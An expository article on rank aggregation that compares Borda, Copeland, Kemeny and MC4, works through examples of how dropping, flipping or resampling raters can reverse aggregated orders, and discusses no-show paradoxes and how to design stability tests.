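# How stable are aggregated rankings when the raters change? Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and MC4

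## Raters, rankings and the four aggregation rules

Rank aggregation combines the preferences of several raters into one ordered list of items. Voting theorists have studied it since the eighteenth century. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) brought it to computer science as a way to merge results from different search engines. A *rater* is a source of preferences between items, usually a person but sometimes a search engine or an automated judge. The raters whose preferences are combined make up the *panel*. The result is usually a *total order*, which places every item strictly above or below every other.

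*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) lists several uses of aggregated rankings, including funding grant proposals, hiring, and comparing colleges, products and language models. Training data is labeled in much the same way. Several annotators mark a comment as toxic or harmless, and a developer merges their marks into the one label that a model learns from. In a hiring example from Lu's *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (2015), a committee member's ranking combines an assessment of skill and experience with a personal view of who would fit in. Two careful members can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and replacing one member would change the data. Such small changes can reverse parts of the final order, so anyone relying on it needs to know which rule produced it and what information the rule uses.

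### From rankings and ratings to pairwise preferences

Whatever form the raters' answers take, the four rules can all start from pairwise preferences. Kadekodi and colleagues store one number for each rater and each pair of items: 1 if the rater prefers the first item, −1 if the rater prefers the second, and 0 if the rater is indifferent. A pairwise vote already has this form. For ratings, compare the two scores that the same rater gave, so that a 4 and a 2 become a preference for the first item and two 4s become indifference. A yes-or-no label works as a rating with two levels. In a ranking, each item wins its comparison with every item further down. (The formula for rankings in the appendix to *Selective Preference Aggregation* treats the larger number as the better one, so anyone who codes first place as 1 must flip the sign.)

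This conversion preserves rankings but discards the size of the gaps between ratings, so a 9 against a 3 and a 5 against a 4 both become a single preference of the same weight. That loss can be welcome when raters use the scale differently and one person's 7 is another's 4. Asking for pairwise votes directly takes more questions, up to 190 for 20 items where ratings would take 20, though Kadekodi and colleagues note that the answers may be more reliable. Direct votes can also show that a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking or rating could record. Missing answers need their own code, because a rater who never saw an item has not judged it equal to another, even if some software stores both cases as 0.

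### Margins, the majority graph and cycles

For two items A and B, the *margin* of A over B is the number of raters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. With five raters, a 3–2 split in favor of A gives a margin of 1, and a 4–1 split gives a margin of 3. The *majority graph* has an arrow from the majority winner to the loser of each pair, but does not show the margins. A graph that also shows the margins is usually called a margin graph or a weighted majority graph.

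Majorities need not line up into an order, even when every rater's own ranking is perfectly consistent. Take three raters:

- the first ranks A over B over C;
- the second ranks B over C over A;
- the third ranks C over A over B.

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) traces the idea back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Any total order must rank one of the three items first, but a majority prefers one of the other two to it, so the order contradicts that majority preference.

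*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) reports how many elections in several collections had no Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other by a pairwise majority. In one collection of small polls, which averaged about 9 voters each, 205 of 974 had no such winner. In another, which averaged about 27 voters each, 6,050 of 22,477 had none. In two collections of political elections, which averaged tens of thousands of voters, the counts were 1 of 364 and 2 of 458. Tied pairs probably explain part of the figure for small polls, since an even number of voters can split evenly. Still, most rating panels resemble the small polls more than the political elections.

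*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) restates an earlier result that if more than two thirds of the raters support every pairwise majority, the majorities form an order, with no cycles. In a cycle of three items, each of the three dissenting minorities would hold less than a third of the raters, so at least one rater would belong to all three majorities. That rater's ranking would have to be circular, which is impossible. In the three-rater example, each majority is exactly two thirds, so the condition is narrowly missed.

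### The four rules

A panel of five raters and three items, free of cycles, will serve to work the rules through.

| Number of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Three raters prefer A to B, four prefer A to C, and three prefer B to C. The margins are 1, 3 and 1, so A is first, B second and C last in the majority graph.

*Borda* gives an item one point for every item that a rater places below it, adds up the points over all raters, and sorts by the total. Here A scores 7, B scores 5 and C scores 3. Jean-Charles de Borda published the method in 1781, and Lu dates its use by the French Academy of Sciences to 1770. When all the rankings are complete and strict, the margins contain everything the rule needs. With p raters and n items,

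Borda score = ½ × [p(n − 1) + the sum of the item's margins over all other items].

The summed margins are 4 for A, 0 for B and −4 for C, which correspond to the Borda scores of 7, 5 and 3. Incomplete rankings are harder to score because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, every way of giving points to items a rater left out gives poor results on some data.

*Copeland* counts how many other items an item beats by a pairwise majority, with half a point for a tie. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. A. H. Copeland proposed the rule in a 1951 seminar paper at the University of Michigan. Some definitions use wins minus losses, which gives the same order, and others count wins alone, which may not. In an example in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016), two of four items have two wins each, but one ties its remaining comparison and the other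 loses it. The two items are therefore level on wins alone but not on wins minus losses.

*Kemeny* picks the total order that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. John Kemeny introduced it in 1959, and its usual formulation rests on a measure of how far apart two orders are. The *Kendall tau distance* between two orders is the share of pairs that they place in opposite order: 0 for identical orders, 1 for an order and its exact reverse. (Many papers report the raw number of such pairs instead, which makes no difference to which order wins.) The Kemeny order has the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. With three items there are only six candidates to check:

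| Order | Individual preferences contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 9 |
| C, B, A | 10 |

So Kemeny agrees with Borda and Copeland on A, B, C. Every order has at least five contradictions, because the raters disagree about every pair and any order contradicts some of them. Madarasi proves that each majority an order overrules adds its margin to that five. The order B, C, A overrules the majorities for A over B (margin 1) and A over C (margin 3), so it has 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 contradictions. When the majorities form a cycle, every order must overrule at least one, and Kemeny chooses an order for which the overruled majorities have the smallest total margin. Several orders can tie, as three do in the three-rater cycle, where each overrules one majority with a margin of 1.

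Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since even ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of items. Dwork and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even with four rankings and asked whether the same is true with three. Peters (2026) proved that it is 25 years later, in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, using a construction found by OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi proved it independently. (With two rankings, either one is already optimal.) Real data are often easier to solve than the worst case. Kadekodi and colleagues computed provably optimal orders for four of their five data sets and used a heuristic only for the fifth, which had 175 items. A published "Kemeny ranking" of a long list may therefore be an approximation,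 so it is worth checking whether it is exact.

*MC4* ranks items by a random walk. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2001 as one of four methods based on Markov chains (processes in which the next step depends only on the current position). From the current item, the walk picks another item uniformly at random and moves there if a majority prefers that item; otherwise it stays where it is. An item's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it. In the five-rater example, the walk eventually reaches A and never leaves, because no item beats A. This determines only first place, so the procedure removes A and starts again, which puts B second and C third.

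Some MC4 software adds a restart parameter that also allows moves, at a reduced probability, to items the majority does not prefer. Freund and Williamson (2018), in *Rank Aggregation*, prove that as this parameter approaches 1, the ranking becomes one that Copeland could have produced. Two analysts who both report "MC4" may therefore have run noticeably different rules.

### What each rule depends on

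When the majority graph has no ties and no cycles, Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 all return the majority order, but Borda may not. For example, if three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A beats both other items by three votes to two. Borda still puts B first, with 7 points to A's 6, because all five raters prefer B to C and Borda counts the size of that margin. Borda's order of A and B therefore depends on how each compares with C.

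Copeland and MC4 use only the direction of each majority, not its size. An example from Freund and Williamson, here with 101 raters, shows how much information this can discard. Fifty raters rank B > A > C, another fifty rank C > B > A, and one ranks A > C > B. All but one rater prefer B to A, but C beats B and A beats C by only 51 votes to 50. The majority graph is therefore a cycle in which every item has one win and one loss, and Copeland and MC4 both produce a three-way tie. Kemeny keeps B above A and overrules one of the two narrow majorities, which leaves B > A > C and C > B > A tied as the best ranking. Borda ranks the items B > C > A.

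Copeland and MC4 can still disagree with each other, since MC4 gives more credit for beating a strong item. Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, compares several rules on five rankings of five items. With the items relabelled P to T, the rankings are:

- P, S, R, Q, T
- T, P, R, S, Q
- Q, R, S, P, T
- Q, R, P, S, T
- S, Q, P, T, R

T loses to every other item. Among the other four, P beats R and S, Q beats P and R, R beats S, and S beats Q, each by three votes to two. These majorities contain cycles. For example, Q beats P, P beats S, and S beats Q.

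| Rule | Information used | Result on the five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Sum of each item's margins | P and Q tied (12 points), S (11), R (10), T (5) |
| Copeland | Majority graph | P and Q tied (3 wins), R and S tied (2), T (0) |
| Kemeny | All the margins | Q, P, R, S, T |
| MC4 | Majority graph | Q (40% of the time), P (30%), S (20%), R (10%), T (0%) |

MC4 ranks S above R, even though a majority prefers R to S. Its random walk spends most of its time at Q and always moves from Q to S, because S is the only item that beats Q. Kemeny's order goes against only one majority, the one for S over Q, and differs from MC4's on one of the ten pairs, a Kendall tau distance of 0.1. To turn tied scores into total orders, Hamdan breaks ties by the items' original numbering, which puts P above Q under both Borda and Copeland. If Q had been numbered first, it would have been on top.

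## Why a few raters can reverse an order

Most rules give each item a score, then sort the items by score. Small changes to the data often change the scores only slightly, but the resulting order either stays the same or changes by at least one swap. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the instability of rankings to the sorting step. When each voter names one favorite, removing one of n voters moves the list of vote shares by a distance of at most √2/n, or about 0.0014 for 1,000 voters. Removing that one voter can still swap two items whose shares are closer than that.

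In their illustration, two items have 51% and 49% of the vote, and these shares become 49% and 51% when one participant leaves. The numbers are schematic. With 100 voters, the leader would still be ahead by 50 votes to 49 after losing one supporter, tied after losing two, and behind only after losing three.

Near-ties are common in real data. Liang and colleagues mention the Netflix movie ratings, where many of the top films have almost identical averages. Much of the theory that promises to recover the right order assumes a minimum gap between scores, so it offers no help with such films. Averaging the scores over many resamples of the data makes them steadier, but two nearly equal scores remain nearly equal. (Their own remedy is to report several possible orders when the scores are close.)

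Borda fits this two-step description well. Copeland and MC4 add a jump before the sort because they reduce each margin to its direction, which one vote can change. Kemeny scores whole orders instead of items. An order's score is the number of preferences it satisfies, which changes gradually, but Kemeny keeps only the best order, and the second best may be very different.

### How much one rater can change

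A rater with strict preferences prefers one item in every pair, so removing that rater changes every margin by exactly one. A margin of 1 becomes 0 or 2, and a margin of 0 becomes 1 in one direction or the other. One departure can therefore create or break a tie, but it cannot reverse a majority. Reversing a margin of m requires removing at least m + 1 raters, and if exactly m + 1 leave, all of them must have been on the winning side.

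Reversing a rater's preference changes the margin between two items more than dropping the rater does. If a rater who preferred A to B now prefers B to A, A loses a vote and B gains one, so the margin moves by two. A margin of 1 in favor of A becomes a margin of 1 in favor of B. A test that changes preferences can therefore reverse majorities that a test dropping the same number of raters could only tie.

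A single rater can change a Borda gap by more. A rater who ranks A above B adds one point to A's lead over B, plus one more for each item ranked between them. With n items, that rater adds from 1 to n − 1 points. In a list of 20 items, dropping a rater who ranked A first and B last cuts A's lead by 19 points, so a lead of 18 becomes a deficit of 1.

With p raters and n items, one rater can move the Borda gap between two items by up to n − 1 points. That is only 1/p of the largest possible gap, p(n − 1), but neighbors in the order are usually much closer than that. The top and bottom scores are at most p(n − 1) points apart, with n − 1 steps between them, so the average step is at most p points. If 15 raters rank 20 items, the average step is at most 15 points, while a single rater can move a gap by up to 19. Borda therefore works poorly when a small panel ranks a long list.

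### Borda and Kemeny can invert a pair whose majority has not changed

Take 52 raters:

- 19 rank A over B over C;
- 17 rank B over C over A;
- 16 rank C over A over B.

Majorities prefer A to B (35 to 17), B to C (36 to 16) and C to A (33 to 19), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda gives A 54 points, B 53 and C 49, which ranks them A > B > C. Kemeny returns the same order because it agrees with 90 individual pairwise preferences, compared with 86 for B > C > A, 84 for C > A > B and fewer for the other three orders.

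Now drop raters from the first group, one at a time.

| Raters dropped | Borda points for A, B, C | Borda order | Margins of A over B, B over C, C over A | Kemeny order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54, 53, 49 | A, B, C | 18, 20, 14 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 52, 52, 49 | A and B tied, then C | 17, 19, 15 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 50, 51, 49 | B, A, C | 16, 18, 16 | A, B, C tied with B, C, A |
| 3 | 48, 50, 49 | B, C, A | 15, 17, 17 | B, C, A |

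After three raters leave, the three agreement counts are 81, 83 and 81, and both rules return B, C, A. The order of A and B is inverted, as is the order of A and C, although no majority has changed. A now ranks below B even though 32 raters still prefer A to B and 17 prefer B to A.

The average Borda scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 2, A's average fell from 1.04 to 0.98, C's rose from 0.94 to 1.00, and B's stayed at 1.02. Liang and colleagues describe this pattern, in which the order changes a lot even though the scores change very little.

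For Borda, C's influence on the gap between A and B can be written out:

A's lead over B = margin of A over B + ½ × (margin of A over C − margin of B over C).

On the full panel this is 18 + ½ × (−14 − 20) = 1. A leads B by 18 in the direct comparison, but the comparisons with C reduce that lead by 17, because C beats A and loses to B. Without the three raters the sum is 15 + ½ × (−17 − 17) = −2, which puts B ahead of A. Every extra item adds another such term, so the direct margin between two items can be a small part of what decides their order.

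Kemeny reaches the same result differently, by breaking the cycle at its weakest majority. At first that is the majority for C over A, with a margin of 14, while the margin of A over B is 18. Each departure adds one to the first margin and takes one from the second, so after three departures they are 17 and 15. The majority for A over B is then the weakest of the three, and Kemeny overrules it instead.

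The majorities form a cycle, so they don't support any order of the three items, and each rule had to pick one on narrow grounds. In that sense neither order is wrong, but the printed list doesn't show the cycle. Someone who reads "B, C, A" will assume that the raters preferred B to A.

Copeland and MC4 tie all three items before and after the change, as they do in any three-item cycle. If the software must print a strict order, the tie-break alone determines it. A program that breaks ties alphabetically prints A, B, C both times, so a stability test would count no inversions even though the result contains no information. Freund and Williamson show that in a three-item cycle, an order chosen by tie-break can contradict nearly twice as many preferences as the best order. Here the worst order, C, B, A, contradicts 90 of the 156 preferences, and the best contradicts 66.

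### Kemeny can move a whole block at once

When Kemeny breaks a cycle in a different place, the ranking usually changes by more than a swap of two adjacent items. In the example, A moved from first to last. With more items, a whole group can move from the top to the bottom.

If each of A, B and C is replaced by a block of five items, such as five versions of the same product, there are 15 items and 105 pairs. Assume every rater keeps the blocks together and agrees on the order inside each one. Each order of the blocks then has 25 times as many disagreements with the raters as before, so Kemeny still ranks all of block A first, then B, then C. Removing the same three raters moves all five A items to the bottom. Each of them changes places with all ten items from the other blocks, which makes 50 inversions, almost half of all pairs.

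On the same panel, Borda ranks the three blocks' first items at the top, then their second items, and so on. All raters agree about the order inside each block, so its first item leads its second by 52 points, while the gaps between blocks are at most 25 points. Dropping the three raters rearranges each group of three but moves nothing between groups, for a total of 10 inversions. The same narrow difference affects both rules, but Kemeny's near-tie is between two orders that are far apart, while Borda's near-ties are between neighboring items.

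Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, studied how much of a collection of rankings an adversary must alter to move the Kemeny order by a given Kendall tau distance. In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the collection was enough to invert more than half of the pairs. The answer depended heavily on how far the raters agreed:

- When all the possible rankings were almost equally common, a small nudge could turn the Kemeny order into its exact reverse.
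- When almost every ranking was the same, only a large attack had any effect.
- When almost all the rankings were one of two that differed in a single adjacent pair, that pair was easy to swap.

Goibert and colleagues connect the last case with fake reviews, which can lift a product above its close alternatives with little effort. These figures are for an attacker who picks the most damaging changes. Losing 5% of the raters at random would normally do much less damage.

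### Copeland and MC4 can turn on a single vote

Copeland and MC4 cannot react to the kind of change that moved Borda and Kemeny above, which altered only the sizes of the margins. Their weakness is the narrow majority. Consider five items whose majorities line up in the order A, B, C, D, E, where A leads D and E by one vote and leads B and C by three or more. A panel of 101 raters can have this form:

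- 51 rank A, B, C, D, E;
- 50 rank D, E, A, B, C.

There are no ties or cycles, so both rules return A, B, C, D, E. Now one rater from the first group moves A from the top to the bottom, which reduces each of A's margins by two. A still beats B and C comfortably, but D and E now beat A by 51 votes to 50.

Copeland gives three wins to B, two each to A, C and D, and one to E. B now ranks above A, though 100 of the 101 raters prefer A to B. The order of A, C and D depends on the tie-break. Breaking ties by the old order gives B, A, C, D, E, with one inversion, while breaking them by the reverse of the old order gives B, D, C, A, E, with four.

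For MC4, the new weights follow from a balance condition. In the long run, the random walk must leave each item as often as it arrives there. It leaves an item for any item that beats it, and arrives from any item that it beats, always with the same probability of 1 in n per step. As Freund and Williamson prove, this means that

(number of items that beat X) × (weight of X) = total weight of the items that X beats.

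Writing a for the weight of A, and so on, gives five equations:

- A loses to D and E and beats B and C, so 2a = b + c.
- B loses to A and beats C, D and E, so b = c + d + e.
- C loses to A and B and beats D and E, so 2c = d + e.
- D loses to B and C and beats A and E, so 2d = a + e.
- E loses to B, C and D and beats A, so 3e = a.

If e = 1, then a = 3, d = 2, c = 1.5 and b = 4.5, for a total of 12. The new order is B, A, D, C, E.

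MC4 reverses two pairs, A with B and C with D, although the majority in each is the same as before. The majorities that changed were those between A and D and between A and E, yet MC4 still ranks A above both. D now beats A, so the walk can move from A to D, and the extra time it spends at D lifts D above C. A stays above D because the walk still moves to A from B, the item with the most weight.

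The other two rules do not react at all. Keeping Kemeny's old order means overruling two majorities, each with a margin of 1, and every other order overrules a larger total. Borda returned A, D, B, E, C before the change, with scores of 304, 251, 203, 150 and 102, and returns it again afterwards, because one rater cannot close gaps of about 50 points. Which rule looks stable depends on where the narrow differences in the data lie. (How often each rule inverts pairs on ordinary data is a matter for experiments.)

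Before the change, A is unbeaten and takes all the MC4 weight, so the weights do not determine the order of B, C, D and E. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) calls such absorbing items a drawback of Markov chain methods and gives an example in which one of five items took all the weight. Software that sorts items by weight would order B, C, D and E by its tie-break rule, and a stability test might then count changes in that arbitrary order as inversions.

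A small restart parameter lets the walk rank every item in a single run. The example has the following weights when the parameter is 0.05.

| Item | Weight before the change | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 24.3% |
| B | 9.7% | 35.8% |
| C | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| D | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| E | 1.2% | 9.0% |

The orders are the ones found above. Dwork and colleagues' procedure, which removes the winner and starts again, also gives A, B, C, D, E before the change. Either method works if the tester uses the same one, with the same settings, on both sides of the comparison. The table also shows that MC4's scores do not change smoothly. A change of one rater in 101 cut A's share of the walk's time from 83% to 24%.

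Dropping that rater instead of changing their ranking leaves 50 raters on each side, so A, B and C each tie with both D and E. Removing one rater cannot reverse a majority, but these ties still have large effects. Copeland, with half a point for each tie, now returns A, D, B, E, C, which inverts three pairs. Kemeny has ten equally good orders, including A, B, C, D, E and D, E, A, B, C, and the software may return any of them. In MC4 without a restart, no other item beats A or D, so the outcome depends on where the walk begins.

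Freund and Williamson built a family of panels to show how far MC4 can stray from the best order. In a version with 20 items and 101 raters, the position of item 1 can depend on a single rater. Fifty raters rank the items from 1 to 20. Another fifty rank them from 2 to 20 and put item 1 last. The last rater agrees with the first fifty, so item 1 beats every other item by 51 votes to 50, and MC4 returns the items in order from 1 to 20.

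Suppose the last rater now moves items 16 to 20 to the top and leaves the rest as they were. Five majorities change, the ones between item 1 and each of those five items. MC4 returns

2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 16, 17, 9, 18, 19, 10, 20, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15.

There are 32 inversions among the 190 pairs, and the majority did not change in any of them. In 31 of the 32, 100 of the 101 raters prefer the item that now ranks lower. Item 1 causes this. The walk spends about 16% of its time there, and whenever it leaves, it moves to one of the last five items in the list, because only those five beat item 1.

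On the same data, Copeland drops item 1 below items 2 to 5 and leaves two ties, while Kemeny's order does not change. The panel is contrived, and MC4 has done well in experiments on real rankings. Still, changing one rater can change the order of two items under MC4, even when nearly all raters prefer the same one.

### When added support makes an item lose

In the 52-rater example, the raters who left had all ranked A first, and A fell, as expected. Under three of the four rules, an item can instead rise when raters who ranked it first leave.

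A rule satisfies *participation* if no rater ever gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away. A failure of this property is a *no-show paradox*. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it puts the Condorcet winner first when one exists, as Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 all do. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, proved that the two properties conflict when there are four or more items and enough raters. The original proof needed 25 raters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the number to 12 and showed that 12 is the minimum. For four items and up to 11 raters, the search found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation, in the form of a table with 1,204,215 entries.

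Nobody ranks items with that table, and a familiar rule can fail much earlier. Brandt and colleagues prove that Kemeny fails with four items and only four raters, however it breaks ties. These four rankings show how:

- C, B, A, D
- D, C, B, A
- A, D, C, B
- B, A, D, C

The raters prefer D to C, C to B, B to A, and A to D, each by three to one. The other two pairs are tied. Kemeny has four equally good orders, one starting with each item. If the tie-break picks D, C, B, A, the first rater, who ranks D last, would get a first-place item they like more by leaving. Without that rater, the only Kemeny order is A, D, C, B. Adding a rater who prefers A to D therefore moves D from second to first and A from first to last. Another tie-break would give a different rater the same complaint, because the four rankings are symmetrical.

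Under Copeland, adding a rater who ranks an item first can move that item out of first place. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) gives an example in which 32 raters compare four items. B and C have two wins each, A has one win and a tie with D, and D has only that tie. A new rater then joins with the ranking B, C, A, D. This breaks the tie between A and D in A's favor, so A also has two wins and shares first place with B and C. If ties are broken alphabetically, B was first before the rater joined and A is first afterwards.

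With three items, the paradox can be avoided. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) proves that, among rules that give the same result when every rater is duplicated, the only Condorcet-consistent ones that avoid it are versions of *maximin*, which picks the item whose worst pairwise result is the least bad. Kemeny always ranks a maximin winner first when there are three items, so it is safe with a fixed tie-break, but Copeland may rank another item first. This protection disappears at four items, and most rankings contain more than four.

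Merging two panels can also change the winner, even when both panels rank the same item first. Felsenthal gives an example with nine items in which Kemeny puts X first for a panel of two raters and for a separate panel of seven. When the nine raters form one panel, Y beats every other item and takes first place. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that every Condorcet-consistent rule has cases like this once there are eight raters, even with three items. However, if two panels have the same unique Kemeny order, the merged panel has it too, because an order that minimizes each panel's disagreements also minimizes their sum.

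These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often the problem arises in real panels. They do show that if dropping a few raters makes A fall below B under Copeland, Kemeny or MC4, a tester cannot infer that those raters preferred A to B, because all of them may have preferred B.

If dropping a group of raters reverses a pair under Borda, at least one of those raters must have preferred the item that fell. A rater who prefers A to B always gives A more points than B, so adding that rater can only increase A's lead over B or reduce its deficit. If A wins before the rater joins, only an item the rater prefers to A can replace it. Moulin's theorem does not apply to Borda, which sometimes fails to rank a Condorcet winner first. Because Borda adds points, if A outscores B in each of several panels, it also outscores B when the panels are merged. When a pair does reverse, the tester can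 calculate exactly how many points each dropped rater contributed to the gap.

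## Setting up a stability test: what to change, how much, and what to count

A stability test changes the data, runs the same rule again and compares the two rankings. The result depends heavily on the change. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer A to B and 48 prefer B to A. If the tester removes a random tenth of the raters, the majority reverses about 12% of the time. If the tester instead draws a new panel of 100 from the same raters, with repeats allowed, the majority reverses about 34% of the time. A reversal rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how the data were changed.

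### Raters, comparisons or a new panel

A test should change whatever could easily have been different. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make this point about grouped data in economics: the right grouping depends on how the researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. If a company recruited 40 annotators from a large pool, another 40 could have done the job, so the test should exchange annotators. If five people are the entire committee, there is no larger pool, and it makes more sense to test whether the ranking depends on any one of them. Sometimes the questions are a sample as well. *JudgmentBench* (2026) handles this case by redrawing the annotators and then the evaluations within each annotator.

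Whole raters are usually the right unit to change because one person's judgments tend to be correlated. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared professional translators who had marked errors in the same machine translations. Some were consistently harsher than others. On average, two raters' rankings of the translation systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese. If there were no ties, this means two raters ordered about 15% and 8% of the system pairs differently.

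*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured stability can depend on what is redrawn. The study used 474 reviews of four London restaurants, written by 132 people. Five locally run language models each scored every review ten times. When the researchers redrew a model's repeated answers, the top restaurant stayed on top in 86% to 100% of the redraws, depending on the model. When they redrew the reviewers, keeping each person's reviews together, it stayed on top in 47% to 71%. A test that only reran the models would therefore have made the winner look much more stable than it was.

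Dropping scattered comparisons has a similar flaw, because the losses mostly average out and the ranking looks steadier than it would if whole raters came and went. A rater who puts A first and B last in a list of 20 adds 19 points to A's Borda lead over B, one for each comparison that A wins. If the tester drops each comparison with 10% probability, that contribution falls by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Dropping the whole rater with 10% probability gives the same average loss but a standard deviation of 5.7.

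The two tests are equivalent for a single majority in which each rater votes once. They differ when a rule adds up many comparisons from the same rater, as Borda does, or when removing one rater weakens several majorities at once.

The difference between removing raters and changing individual preferences is largest on small panels. Kadekodi and colleagues drop or flip 10% of individual preferences, and two of their five data sets have only five raters. In a typical run on the law-school data, each of the five rankings loses about a tenth of its comparisons, but all five stay in the data. Removing one of five raters takes out 20% of the data and all of that rater's view.

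Raters may also vote on the same pair many times, for example when they compare two chatbots on 50 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of scores counts as one observation if the scores are perfectly correlated, and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. Between these extremes, a standard approximation estimates the number of independent votes by dividing the total by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of votes per rater and r is the correlation between votes from the same rater. Seven raters with 50 votes each give 350 votes, but with a correlation of only 0.1, these are worth about 59 independent votes.

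*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, computes its intervals from 1,000 resamples of 2,696 individual votes. Only seven annotators cast those votes, so the intervals do not show whether seven other annotators would produce the same ranking.

### Dropping, flipping and redrawing

Each operation imitates a different event:

- **Dropping** a share of the raters imitates people who never answered.
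- **Flipping** preferences imitates mistakes, such as misclicks or swapped labels.
- **Leaving out one rater at a time** shows whether the order depends on a single person.
- **The bootstrap** imitates recruiting a new panel. From a panel of n raters it draws n at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and, in a large panel, about 37% do not appear at all.

Flipping single comparisons can turn a ranking into a circular one that no rater could have submitted. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) mentions two changes that avoid this: replacing the whole ranking with a random one, or swapping two randomly chosen items.

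For a single pair, a short calculation shows how severe each test is. Let the margin be m among n raters, each of whom counts as +1 or −1. If each rater leaves with a probability of 10%, the margin that remains is 0.9m on average. Each vote adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.3√n. The average is therefore 3m/√n standard deviations above zero, and

probability that a 10% drop reverses the majority ≈ Φ(−3m/√n),

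where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

In a bootstrap panel, the margin is still m on average, but each of the n draws adds almost 1 to the variance (as long as m is small compared with n). This gives

probability that a bootstrap panel reverses the majority ≈ Φ(−m/√n).

The same reasoning gives Φ(−(m/√n) × √((1 − q)/q)) for dropping a share q of the raters. This equals the bootstrap figure when q is one half, so dropping half the panel is about as severe as a bootstrap. Flipping each vote with probability δ gives Φ(−(1 − 2δ)m / (2√(δ(1 − δ)n))), or Φ(−1.33m/√n) when δ is 10%.

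| Change to the data | Chance of reversal, margin of 4 among 100 raters | Average chance, evenly split population |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 10% of the votes | 12% | 10% |
| Replace 10% with random votes | 20% | 14% |
| Flip 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Drop 50% | 34% | 25% |
| Bootstrap | 34% | 25% |

These formulas treat the margin as a continuous number, so they count about half of all ties as reversals. If exactly ten of the 100 raters leave, the exact chances are 6% for a reversal and 13% for a tie. For a bootstrap panel, they are about 31% and 7%. With fewer than about 30 raters, simulating or going through every case works better. With five raters, there are only five ways to leave one out and 126 different bootstrap panels.

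Borda needs a small adjustment, because a rater can add more than one point to the gap between two items. The Borda gap replaces m, and the square root of the sum of the raters' squared contributions to that gap replaces √n. In the earlier example, 35 of the 52 raters each added one point to A's lead over B and the other 17 each subtracted two, so A led by one point and the squares sum to 103. A bootstrap panel reverses the Borda order of A and B about 46% of the time, since Φ(−1/√103) = 0.46. It reverses the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 18, less than 1% of the time.

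### Pairs that are close in the population

The last column of the table averages over panels in which every rater is equally likely to prefer either item, so it does not depend on the observed margin. The figures come from research on the *noise stability* of majority rule, which studies how often random errors change the outcome of a vote.

O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, imagines voting machines that record each vote wrongly with probability δ. In a large electorate, the true margin and the recorded margin behave like two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 2δ. A formula due to Sheppard gives the probability that they have opposite signs:

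probability that flipping reverses the majority ≈ (1/π) × arccos(1 − 2δ).

For δ = 10%, this is 20%. *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions* (Mossel, 2009) covers dropped votes with a result on predicting an election from a random sample of its voters. If each vote stays with probability s, the majority of the remaining votes differs from the full majority with probability (1/π) × arccos(√s), or about 10% when s = 0.9. Heilman replaces each "corrupted" vote with a random one, which leaves about half of those votes unchanged, and gets 14%. A report of only "10% noise" could mean any of the three. On a large panel, none of these figures depends on the number of raters.

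Stability alone is not a reason to choose a rule. O'Donnell points out that the most stable unbiased way to decide between two options is to let one voter decide. Flipping 10% of the votes then changes the outcome only 10% of the time. If no single voter is allowed much influence, majority rule is about as stable as a fair rule can be.

The bootstrap underestimates, on average, how often evenly split pairs reverse. If the population is evenly split, a fresh panel contradicts the first one half the time, but the bootstrap figure averages 25%. This is because the bootstrap treats the observed margin as the true one, and even an evenly split population usually produces some margin, averaging about 8 votes with 100 raters. For any one such pair, the bootstrap figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 50%, and a larger panel does not narrow that range.

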